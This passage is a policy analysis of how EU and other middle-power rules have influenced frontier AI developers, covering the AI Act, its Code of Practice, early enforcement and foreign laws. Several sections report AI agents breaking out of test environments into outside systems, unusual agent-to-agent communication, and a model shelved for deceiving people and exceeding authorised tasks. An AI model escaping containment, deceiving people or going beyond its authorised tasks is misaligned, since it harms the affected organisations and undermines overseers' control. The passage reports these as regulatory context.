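Developers usually made the easiest change that would restore access, and usually only where a regulator had demanded it. This fits Siegmann and Anderljung's theory that companies offer different versions of a product in different markets when they can make the changes late in production. The two clearest worldwide changes, ChatGPT's history switch and Grok's limit on editing photographs, were easy to apply everywhere. Grok's limit also addressed a scandal that had spread well beyond the countries that blocked Grok.

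No developer in these cases tested a model more thoroughly for dangerous abilities or protected its weights better, but the regulators were enforcing laws on privacy and harmful images and asked for neither. The cases therefore can't show how a developer would respond to a rule about catastrophic risk, though they show that a middle power can get a quick response from a frontier developer. Italy got its changes within a month by blocking the service and setting conditions for its return. It took another year and a half to issue a fine, which a court then overturned.

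The threat worked best when the developer wanted the market and could meet the conditions cheaply. A demand to retrain a model would be expensive to meet.

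## What developers changed under the European Union's rules for AI models

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to test them for dangerous abilities and protect their weights, unlike the rules behind the restrictions on ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek. It is therefore the closest to a direct test of whether a jurisdiction behind the frontier can change safety practice at the frontier, although the enforcement record covers only a few months.

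### Who signed the Code of Practice

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three chapters of the voluntary Code of Practice, as did Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral. The European Commission listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, fewer than the 26 or so first reported. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta refused to sign, and none of China's best-known developers is on the list.

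xAI's partial signature matters little for catastrophic risk, because the company signed the chapter on such risks. The absence of Chinese developers matters more. The Act still binds them, but its heavier duties may not apply to some of their models. The law firm Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* notes that a model distilled from a stronger one can reach similar abilities with much less computing power. Under the Commission's guidelines, the computing power used to train the stronger model doesn't count towards the threshold for the heavier duties.

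The benefits of signing are uncertain. The European Commission promises signatories "increased trust", and Christoph adds that companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. But Slaughter and May note that following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

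### What the Code added to existing safety policies

The experts who drafted the safety chapter borrowed heavily from what leading developers already did. The table compares the chapter's main duties with those earlier practices.

| Duty | What the Code requires | What leading developers already did | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks of mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and continue only if they are acceptable | Tested for help with weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | Manipulation as a compulsory subject |
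| Outside evaluation | Use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available | Gave government institutes and private testers access to some models | A duty, though with wide exceptions |
| Security | Protect weights at least from insiders and from outside attackers other than states | Set security levels that rose with a model's abilities | A shared minimum |
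| Incident reports | Send the AI Office a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Published accounts when they chose to | Deadlines, and a regulator to report to |
| Model reports | Give the AI Office a safety report when a model goes on sale | Published similar reports, sometimes late | Details of internal use and future plans |

Safety reporting changed most. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, several weeks before it published a safety report, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the next month without one. A signatory to the EU's code of practice that did either in Europe with a new model in the systemic-risk tier would now normally be breaking its commitments under the code.

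The reports also cover matters that developers had mostly kept to themselves. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that a company must describe how it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline the techniques it plans to use to improve the model over the next six months. Regulators could therefore learn of a danger before the model reaches customers. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. However, the full reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether writing them led anyone to change a model.

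Developers' public policies show few changes that clearly came from the Code, which the Commission published in July 2025:

| Developer | Policy before the Code | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A 2023 policy with a promise to pause if safeguards were not ready | Dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | A framework rewritten in April 2025 | Still used the same thresholds in September 2026 |
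| Google | A framework from May 2024 | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 |
| xAI | A draft from February 2025 | Published a finished policy in August 2025, weeks after signing |
| Meta (did not sign) | A framework from February 2025 | Remained outside the Code |

Google's addition matches one of the four risks that the Code requires developers to assess, and it came two months after the Code, so the Code probably had some influence. xAI's timing also suggests some influence, although the company had already promised a finished policy for May and missed that deadline. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks three months before the Code was published. The Code's requirement to assess manipulation therefore covered a risk that OpenAI had just dropped, but OpenAI could meet it in documents that only the AI Office sees.

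Anthropic loosened its best-known promise seven months after signing the Code. It could do so because the Code lets each company define what level of risk is acceptable. This is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that the Code locks in high standards.

Signing did not prevent serious accidents either. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Meta's Muse Spark model also broke into outside systems, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. It adds that OpenAI staff had noticed unusual communication between agents in May and let the training continue. There were too few accidents to show whether signatories are safer than Meta, but OpenAI and Anthropic both lost control of agents after promising to manage that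 risk.

### The first enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv about the requests that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*), and Huxiu reports that she publicly confirmed them on 29 August.

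TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests. One set of requests dealt with the safety of the most advanced models. The other dealt with copyright and training data, and focused on companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published the required summaries.

The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Under the Code, security includes protecting weights from theft. The questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Because the questions concern how a developer handles its models, they are more relevant to safety than a demand for another public document, but they don't oblige the developer to improve its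 practices.

A second round of questions concerned the summer's accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The AI Office then asked about every case in which a model had broken containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what the company had changed as a result. The Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. In November the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

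As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not found that either company broke the law, and it has not fined anyone.

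That is quick by the Commission's standards. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first case against X within months after that law's duties took effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

The AI Office has few people for this work. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit responsible for evaluating the most advanced models at 36 people, roughly one for each provider that received a request. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández says Virkkunen put the figure slightly higher, at more than 40 of the AI Office's more than 140 staff. Christoph reports that the campaign group Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

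Staff shortages matter because companies largely assess themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. The Commission now has detailed procedures for running its own tests. Rules that took effect on 10 August set out how companies must give the Commission access to a model and how it appoints outside experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

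The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* reports that the EU spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it. Virkkunen had already pointed out that such access would become compulsory in August where necessary, so the approaching deadline may have helped persuade the company.

American trade policy could also discourage enforcement. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs.

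### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on whether the EU's rules apply to a model before it is on the EU market. The accidents happened during testing, and Euronews reported that the models involved were not yet on that market.

Lawyers who read the Act narrowly can rely on several provisions. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of models not yet on the market. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory explanation, providers' duties apply once a model is on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the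 development and testing activity". He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

There are at least three arguments for a broader reading:

- **The model escaped into the market.** A Commission official told Euronews that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from testing and then affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in Europe, and the break-in affected some of them. In Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), this argument appears alongside the Commission's comparison with a virus escaping from a laboratory.
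- **The company was already using the model.** Under Article 3(11), a company can put an AI system into service by supplying it for its own use in the EU. Recital 97 treats a general-purpose model as being on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. Pistillo finds this the more persuasive route to covering internal use.
- **The duties reach back to development.** Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from development. Under the Code, they must do this throughout a model's life, including before it goes on sale.

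The argument that the escape made the Act apply is the weakest. Under Articles 3(9) and 3(10), placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face. Article 2(8)'s exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a trial meant to gather data outside the laboratory, and an accident fits that definition poorly.

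Pistillo's argument is stronger for an agent that employees use every day, but it requires a link to Europe. An agent that writes code for staff in OpenAI's Dublin office could qualify, while one tested only by researchers in San Francisco probably would not. Recital 97 excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights. However, the Commission says this exclusion does not cover models with systemic risk.

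The third argument is the strongest if the developer later sells the model in Europe, because the company's duty to manage the model's risks would then cover the earlier tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested a similar approach, which would treat the accidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Next Web reported that one of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, the exclusion for models not yet on the market would be hard to apply to it. The rules would be much harder to apply to a model that OpenAI never sold in Europe.

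Virkkunen insisted on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). A company fined by the Commission can ask the EU's Court of Justice to decide whether she is right.

A win for the Commission could affect safety beyond Europe. A developer can't know where an escaped agent will go, so to protect Europeans it would have to secure its test environments against every escape. If the Commission loses, the EU will have little say over the months when a company tests and uses its strongest models in private.

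### What the disclosure records show

Information about companies' practices is much easier to collect where the Act involves public documents. The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined the AI disclosures of 2,973 companies around the world. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 13 percent had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53 percent cited the AI Act, and 47 percent of the companies that cited it had their headquarters outside the EU.

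The foundation calls this a Brussels effect, but the numbers are small. Its figures work out to about 386 companies with a framework and about 205 that cited the Act. Only about 96 of the 205, or 3 percent of the sample, were outside the EU, and about a third of those 96 were American.

The article's opening claim that nearly half the citing companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act is also wrong, or at least unproven. A company in Tokyo that sells an AI product in France must comply with the Act, so its disclosure may simply describe a legal duty. The data cover companies in every industry, most of which use AI models rather than train them, and a company can cite a law without changing its products because of it. Companies that cited the Act had better paperwork, such as a clear AI plan and oversight by the board, but only 12.4 percent of all companies had a policy requiring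 a person to review individual AI decisions.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, checked whether developers had met one of the Act's simplest duties, publishing a summary of their training content. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that when enforcement began, researchers had found 39 summaries and believed another 20 models needed one, so about a third would be missing.

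The summaries the researchers did find were mostly poor, typically earning a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No company named the websites it had collected data from, although the template includes a question about them. The researchers found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. OpenAI had published one for its GPT-5.6 Luna model but not for the related GPT-5.6 Sol.

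The lab calls its analysis preliminary, and some of the 20 may not be violations. For example, if Luna is the base model for Sol, OpenAI might not need a second summary. Still, companies had a year to prepare these documents, which cost little compared with retraining a model. If many did so little when anyone could check, there is reason to doubt they did much more in confidential safety reports.

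The clearest worldwide change came from another part of the Act, which requires AI companies to mark generated content so that software can recognise it. According to Slaughter and May, Anthropic decided to put a hidden watermark in its models' text globally and explicitly linked the decision to the Act. The watermark slightly influences which words the model chooses, and this angered some users, who feared it would make the text worse.

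Slaughter and May suspect that Anthropic did this partly to save computing power, because running a separate version for Europe can be very expensive. If so, that expense produced a de facto Brussels effect. A watermark may help readers recognise AI text, but it doesn't reduce a model's ability to plan a cyberattack.

### Accidents, tests and pressure from Washington

OpenAI made much larger safety changes in the same months, mostly in response to its own accidents and tests. Besides the two-week pause it announced on 18 August 2026, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

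In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes the rules it adopted. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop output from a training job's model within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. These rules apply before release, when the EU's legal authority is most doubtful.

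OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had failed to meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. No regulator had ordered the delay, which cost OpenAI sales in every market.

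The dates suggest that the EU's requests did not cause these decisions. OpenAI announced the first pause six days before the AI Office sent any formal request. The second round of requests became public in October, after the second pause had ended and the news about GPT-6.1 Astra was out. But OpenAI knew that the Commission's powers had begun on 2 August, and the Commission was already talking to the company about the break-in. Fear of a European fine could have strengthened the case for caution inside OpenAI, even if it was not the main reason.

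Developers also faced pressure in the United States. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny. A non-profit organisation sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face break-in. The US government had also set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give it access to certain frontier models before release. Slaughter and May think outside testing of this kind could do more than the AI Act, which mostly relies on developers to test their own models.

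Washington's involvement can also weaken testing elsewhere. In September the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month. The institute relies on developers' cooperation, whereas the EU has a legal right to demand access to models on its market. That right may become more valuable as Washington tightens its control.

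### How much credit Brussels deserves

The changes with the strongest link to the EU are mostly about information. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Change | Likely main cause | Credit to Brussels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of training content | The AI Act | Nearly all |
| Anthropic's worldwide watermark | The AI Act and the cost of a separate European version | Most |
| Confidential reports to the AI Office | The AI Act and the Code | Most, but their effect on models is unknown |
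| EU access to Mythos | Months of requests and the approaching powers | Some |
| Google's manipulation threshold and xAI's finished policy | Several possible causes | Some, judging by the timing |
| OpenAI's pauses and containment rules | Its own accidents | Little |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own tests | Little |

Confidentiality makes these judgements uncertain in both directions. The AI Office may have persuaded a developer to run a test or fix a weakness without anyone outside knowing. But developers have reason to give the AI Office new descriptions of work they were doing anyway. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, so the EU's influence is even harder to isolate.

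The EU's best opportunity may be to make developers keep the improvements they have already chosen. OpenAI could relax its new containment rules once memories of the break-in fade. Under Article 93 of the Act, a company can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding. If OpenAI settled an investigation by committing to its ban on live internet access during training, the Commission could enforce the ban. Since OpenAI has already adopted it, keeping it would burden the company much less than accepting a new safeguard designed in Brussels.

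## Laws in other follower jurisdictions and the dispute over their influence

The EU would have more influence over developers if other governments adopted similar duties, because each additional market with the same rule gives developers less reason to limit a safety measure to Europe. Few governments have adopted such duties. Many have written about the risks of general-purpose AI, but mostly in non-binding strategies and guidance.

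### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues searched official publications from the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions in June and July 2026. They kept the 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or dealt with risks specific to it. They usually recorded each relevant section as one provision and noted its legal force, who had to act and at what stage. They also recorded when a complete search found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

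The survey covers four areas, which follow a risk from its first assessment to the report of an accident.

| Area | What counted | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Duties to assess risks that could seriously harm a whole sector or society | Fewer than a quarter of provisions require anyone to share the results with a named authority |
| Evaluation | Duties to test a model or check claims about it | Only 6 of 136 provisions are in binding law |
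| Prohibitions and monitoring | Bans on uses, abilities or outcomes, and duties to detect breaches | 56 percent of the 127 bans leave open who would notice a breach |
| Incident reporting | Duties to report serious harm | Only 3 of 27 provisions set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it |

Schwab and colleagues found 382 provisions, 85 of which (22 percent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil has 18, together more than half. About half of the jurisdictions have no binding rule of their own.

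Sixteen jurisdictions are active in at least three areas according to the paper's summary, but fifteen according to its conclusion. Sixteen is a generous count, since Germany qualifies only through EU law and Chile only through a bill that has not passed. The paper is also inconsistent about whether Taiwan has any rule on evaluation.

The bans are a poor match for the gravest risks. Ninety concern how people use AI, and only 24 concern what a model can do. One deals with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none deals with a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A regulator can test for a dangerous ability before release, but can usually enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

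These counts measure how much governments have written, not how much they demand. A long guideline can produce more records than a short law with one strong duty. The researchers also based their categories partly on the AI Act, which helps the EU score well, and left out military and national security rules. Guidance that isn't legally binding can also have more force than its legal form suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignored its central bank's guidance would risk its licence.

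### What three laws ask of a foreign developer

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the closest equivalent to the EU's rules for frontier models. It applies to foreign companies whose AI affects users in South Korea, and larger ones must appoint a local representative. Developers must assess and manage risks only for models that took at least 10^26 operations to train, are among the most advanced, and could cause severe harm. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so many models are subject to such duties in Europe but not in South Korea. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists only three models that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 operations in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The true number is probably higher, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use.

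It is less clear whether the Korean law requires developers to test their models. Schwab and colleagues write in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding evaluation duty for model developers, but in their chapter on evaluation they list Article 30 of the Korean law as such a duty. That article deals with outside verification and certification, which CEPA, another Washington think tank, describes as voluntary. The summary therefore seems more accurate, although a company can hardly assess a model's risks without testing it.

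According to CEPA, the Korean law caps fines at 30 million won, or about €21,000. The EU's maximum fine for a model provider is at least €15 million, about 700 times as much. The Korean fine is unlikely to make a frontier developer comply, though the developer might do so to stay on good terms with the Korean government.

India's 2026 rules for online intermediaries, such as social networks, target what people do with AI. Platforms must remove unlawful material within short deadlines and report certain offences, and a platform that fails to act can lose its protection from liability for users' posts. The rules affect foreign developers that also run a platform, as xAI does with X, but they do not require a developer that only sells access to a model to test it or report its failures.

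The United Kingdom's twelve binding provisions are all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none imposes a duty on a company as the provider of a general-purpose model. British officials have far more technical knowledge of frontier models than Korean law requires anyone to give the Korean government, but they got it through the AI Security Institute's voluntary agreements with developers.

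### Few copies of the AI Act

CEPA found few governments following the EU. Peru had passed laws similar to the EU's, and Canada and Brazil were drafting them. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Brazil's bill passed the Senate in late 2024 but had not become law when Schwab and colleagues finished their survey. Norway is adopting the EU AI Act, but Switzerland decided to make smaller changes to its existing laws.

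CEPA gives several reasons: the Act is complicated, it imposes costs before a product goes on sale, and many governments expect more benefit than harm from AI. Domestic politics also matter. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form. One of them said the bill was closely modelled on the AI Act. Universities, companies and campaign groups had opposed it, and the government that took office in March 2026 did not support it.

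The governments that borrowed from the EU mostly copied its treatment of high-risk uses, such as hiring. No other jurisdiction in the survey adopted the Act's category of general-purpose models by name. The borrowing partly supports Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast that other countries would copy parts of the law, but the parts that concern frontier models have spread least.

### The overlap with American state laws

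The closest parallels are in the United States, although Siegmann and Anderljung thought copying was less likely there than in China. CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state laws and bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a proposal by Anthropic, and the commitments leading developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Under all nine, developers are expected to write a safety framework, publish at least a summary of it, and assess and reduce risks. They differ more in which models and dangers they cover, as the table shows for the EU and the two states whose laws passed first.

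| Feature | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^25 operations, or chosen by the Commission | Above 10^26 operations, if the developer's revenue is at least $500 million a year |
| Risks covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation | Weapons, cyberattacks, other serious crimes and loss of control |
| Outside evaluation | Expected under the Code, with exceptions | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it |
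| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

CSIS doubts that a Brussels effect explains the similarities. Many of the same people and companies worked on several of these texts at about the same time. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported an earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, and then helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the Code and the report that preceded California's law.

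CSIS has a reason to play down European influence. It wants the federal government to build on the state laws, and an administration hostile to European regulation would be less likely to adopt rules that looked European. But one of the two CSIS authors advises a political group in the European Parliament and has no obvious reason to deny the EU credit.

The details mostly support CSIS. The state laws lack the EU's lower threshold, its power to designate smaller models and its duty to consider manipulation. If the states had copied Brussels, their laws would probably contain some of these distinctively European features. Their threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which European negotiators also consulted. Anthropic had published a safety framework in 2023, before any of these laws existed. The shared duties therefore probably come more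 from companies' earlier practice than from the EU.

Europe could still have made a smaller contribution. A developer that already has to prepare a safety framework for the EU loses little by accepting a similar duty in California, so it may object less. CSIS doesn't test this, and any such effect would be hard to separate from the companies' own reasons for having these frameworks.

Copying between the states is easier to see. In 2024, California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. California passed a milder law a year later, and New York then narrowed its own bill to resemble it. An earlier version of the New York bill would have banned the release of models that posed too high a risk. Illinois has gone further than California by requiring outside evaluation. In June 2026, two members of Congress published a draft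 federal law based on the same core duties. The draft would also block state laws on AI development for three years.

Laws that follow company practice seldom require much that is new, but they make existing practice harder to abandon. They also come from places with more direct power over developers. A middle power that wants to affect frontier models might therefore achieve more by helping an American state or a developer design a workable test than by passing a law like the EU's.

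### The case for giving up on the frontier

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that middle powers should stop trying to change how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He thinks this strategy was always somewhat flawed and has become untenable. In his view, foreign rules work best when officials settle the details before politicians take much notice, and AI is now too prominent for that. If a European rule became a real burden, a developer could ask the US government to fight it.

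Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm. American opponents of regulation can dismiss safety rules as European imports. Governments of middle powers may distrust advisers who want them to use their limited influence on a global problem instead of national interests. He thinks safety advocates should work on defences against misuse, protecting workers and public revenue from economic disruption, and avoiding wars that AI might provoke.

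He does see some value in the EU's work on frontier models, and calls the Code's safety chapter "a very effective implementation tool". But he doubts whether the EU could enforce it against American opposition, and whether it adds enough to California's law to justify the effort.

In Reed's interview with him, Leicht proposes that allied democracies reduce their dependence by building their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. That would let them affect development directly, though race models suggest that a new project close to the leader could make the leader less careful. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, replies that allies should take a smaller step first, and warns that a bet on frontier models could be a costly mistake if AI splits into many specialised systems.

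Other replies question the choice between national and global aims. Oladimeji argues from Nigeria's position that a policymaker who understands AI risks can better protect Nigerians and is more useful in international negotiations. He accepts that middle powers probably can't stop the race. Forethought, a research organisation, wants middle powers to preserve their economic and military leverage, partly by insisting on access to American models on equal terms, so that they could later demand that superintelligent AI refuse to help the United States or China disempower them. That demand would be an attempt to shape frontier development for the middle powers' own protection.

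Schwab and colleagues respond that most middle powers have already moved in the direction Leicht recommends. Nearly all of these countries' rules apply to companies that use AI, public buyers, online platforms and banks. The researchers regard this as a different design rather than a failed attempt to regulate developers. They also see a modest way for a government to gain influence over models without waiting for a treaty, by attaching legal consequences to the tests that public institutes already run.

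The survey only partly addresses Leicht's objection, because it shows what governments have written and he doubts whether such rules work. Regulating how a bank uses a chatbot also differs from preparing hospitals for a biological attack or finding new revenue if AI replaces taxpayers. Whether that kind of preparation would reduce risk more than regulation depends on how people in these countries use AI.

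Later events have also weakened some of Leicht's premises. Despite the delays to the AI Act he cites, the Commission used its powers over frontier developers within three weeks of receiving them. The EU's rules go further than California's in some respects, since the Commission can demand access to a model or restrict its sale. California, New York and Illinois passed laws despite the European label, although CSIS's effort to deny European influence suggests that the label is a handicap in Washington.

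His claim about wasted effort is weaker for the EU, which has already done most of the political work of writing its law and would save little effort by giving up enforcement now. It is much stronger for Chile or Kenya, which would have to pass a law and build a regulator from scratch.

### American pressure on foreign rules

Leicht's prediction of retaliation has the most evidence behind it, most of it from digital taxes and rules on online speech. At the Paris summit in February 2025 where Vice President Vance criticised AI regulation, the United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the final declaration, as ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported. Washington has since used several kinds of pressure:

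- **Trade talks:** In June 2025, President Trump broke off talks with Canada over its tax on large online companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later.
- **Trade terms:** In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU confirmed that it would not introduce fees for heavy users of telecoms networks, which would have fallen mainly on American companies.
- **Tariff threats:** The same month, Trump threatened countries that had digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory with tariffs and limits on chip exports.
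- **Sanctions on officials:** In July 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge who had ordered American social networks to block accounts. It was also responding to the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, and it lifted the sanctions in December.
- **Travel bans:** In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the bloc's rules for online platforms, and four European campaigners from entering the country.

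Canada's tax is the clearest case of a government dropping a measure because of American pressure, though it was not an AI safety rule. India also abolished a tax on online advertising in 2025 while negotiating with Washington, but it may have had other reasons.

The nearest AI case is a proposed EU law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. In February 2025, in the same week as Vance's speech, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. It said it saw no prospect of agreement among European legislators, and officials denied giving in to the United States. The timing alone is weak evidence that they did, because the proposal had been stuck for some time and European companies opposed it too.

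American pressure doesn't always work. Despite repeated threats, the Commission fined X in December 2025 under its rules for online platforms, and fined Google in July 2026. But a safety rule for frontier AI may be easier to give up in negotiations than a tax or a competition rule. A government that drops a tax loses revenue, whereas much of the benefit of a safer model goes to people in other countries. A trade minister protecting carmakers from tariffs may therefore consider the safety rule a small concession. The EU can resist better than Chile or Kenya because the United States would lose more from a trade war with it.

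### What joint action adds

Governments that act together are harder to punish individually. On 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call, a declaration on the safety of advanced AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that six countries and ten companies signed. But Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the same day, lists nine governments, including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The US Treasury secretary took part, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.

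The companies that signed agreed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Signatories also plan to publish test results in a standard format and improve warnings about serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

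The promise about shutdown is the most interesting for safety. It covers the period before release, when the reach of the AI Act is in doubt, and it revives, as a voluntary commitment, a requirement that American states had abandoned. But after its own accidents, OpenAI had already built a system to halt its training jobs, so the Call may have changed nothing there. The Call sets no deadlines, penalties or common limits on risk. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

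An earlier Paris declaration shows that the number of signatures matters little. In February 2025, 58 countries, including China, endorsed "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United Kingdom refused to sign, partly because it found the text too vague. Far fewer governments support the 2026 Call, but its supporters include two leading frontier developers and its promises are more specific.

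Follow-up will be difficult. In 2026 the G7 discussed sharing information about incidents, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the leaders' texts did not mention the group's existing system for AI companies to report on their practices. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that the United Kingdom wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, where it would need support from both Washington and Beijing.

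Middle powers could also act as trusted inspectors. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) argues that countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India can gain influence by certifying and auditing AI systems, because the United States and China can't easily verify each other's claims. Singapore already publishes a testing toolkit, but no law requires foreign developers to use it. The arrangement would work only if both powers gave inspectors enough access to find problems that would embarrass them. The Paris Call could help by making test methods and results easier to compare, but neither the United States nor China has agreed to take part.

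## Usage data: what adoption in follower jurisdictions does to risk

Few governments behind the frontier have passed laws on frontier models, but their residents use those models heavily. About a billion people now use generative AI, and more than nine in ten live outside the United States. Their spending helps pay for new models, and the way they use AI affects how much damage an attack or a failure can do.

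### How many people use AI, and where

Microsoft estimates the share of each country's working-age population (ages 15 to 64) that uses generative AI. The first-quarter figures below come from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The newer figures come from the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), except for Japan's, which come from the Chinese news site Ifeng's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

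| Place | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| Canada | 37.3% | 38.5% |
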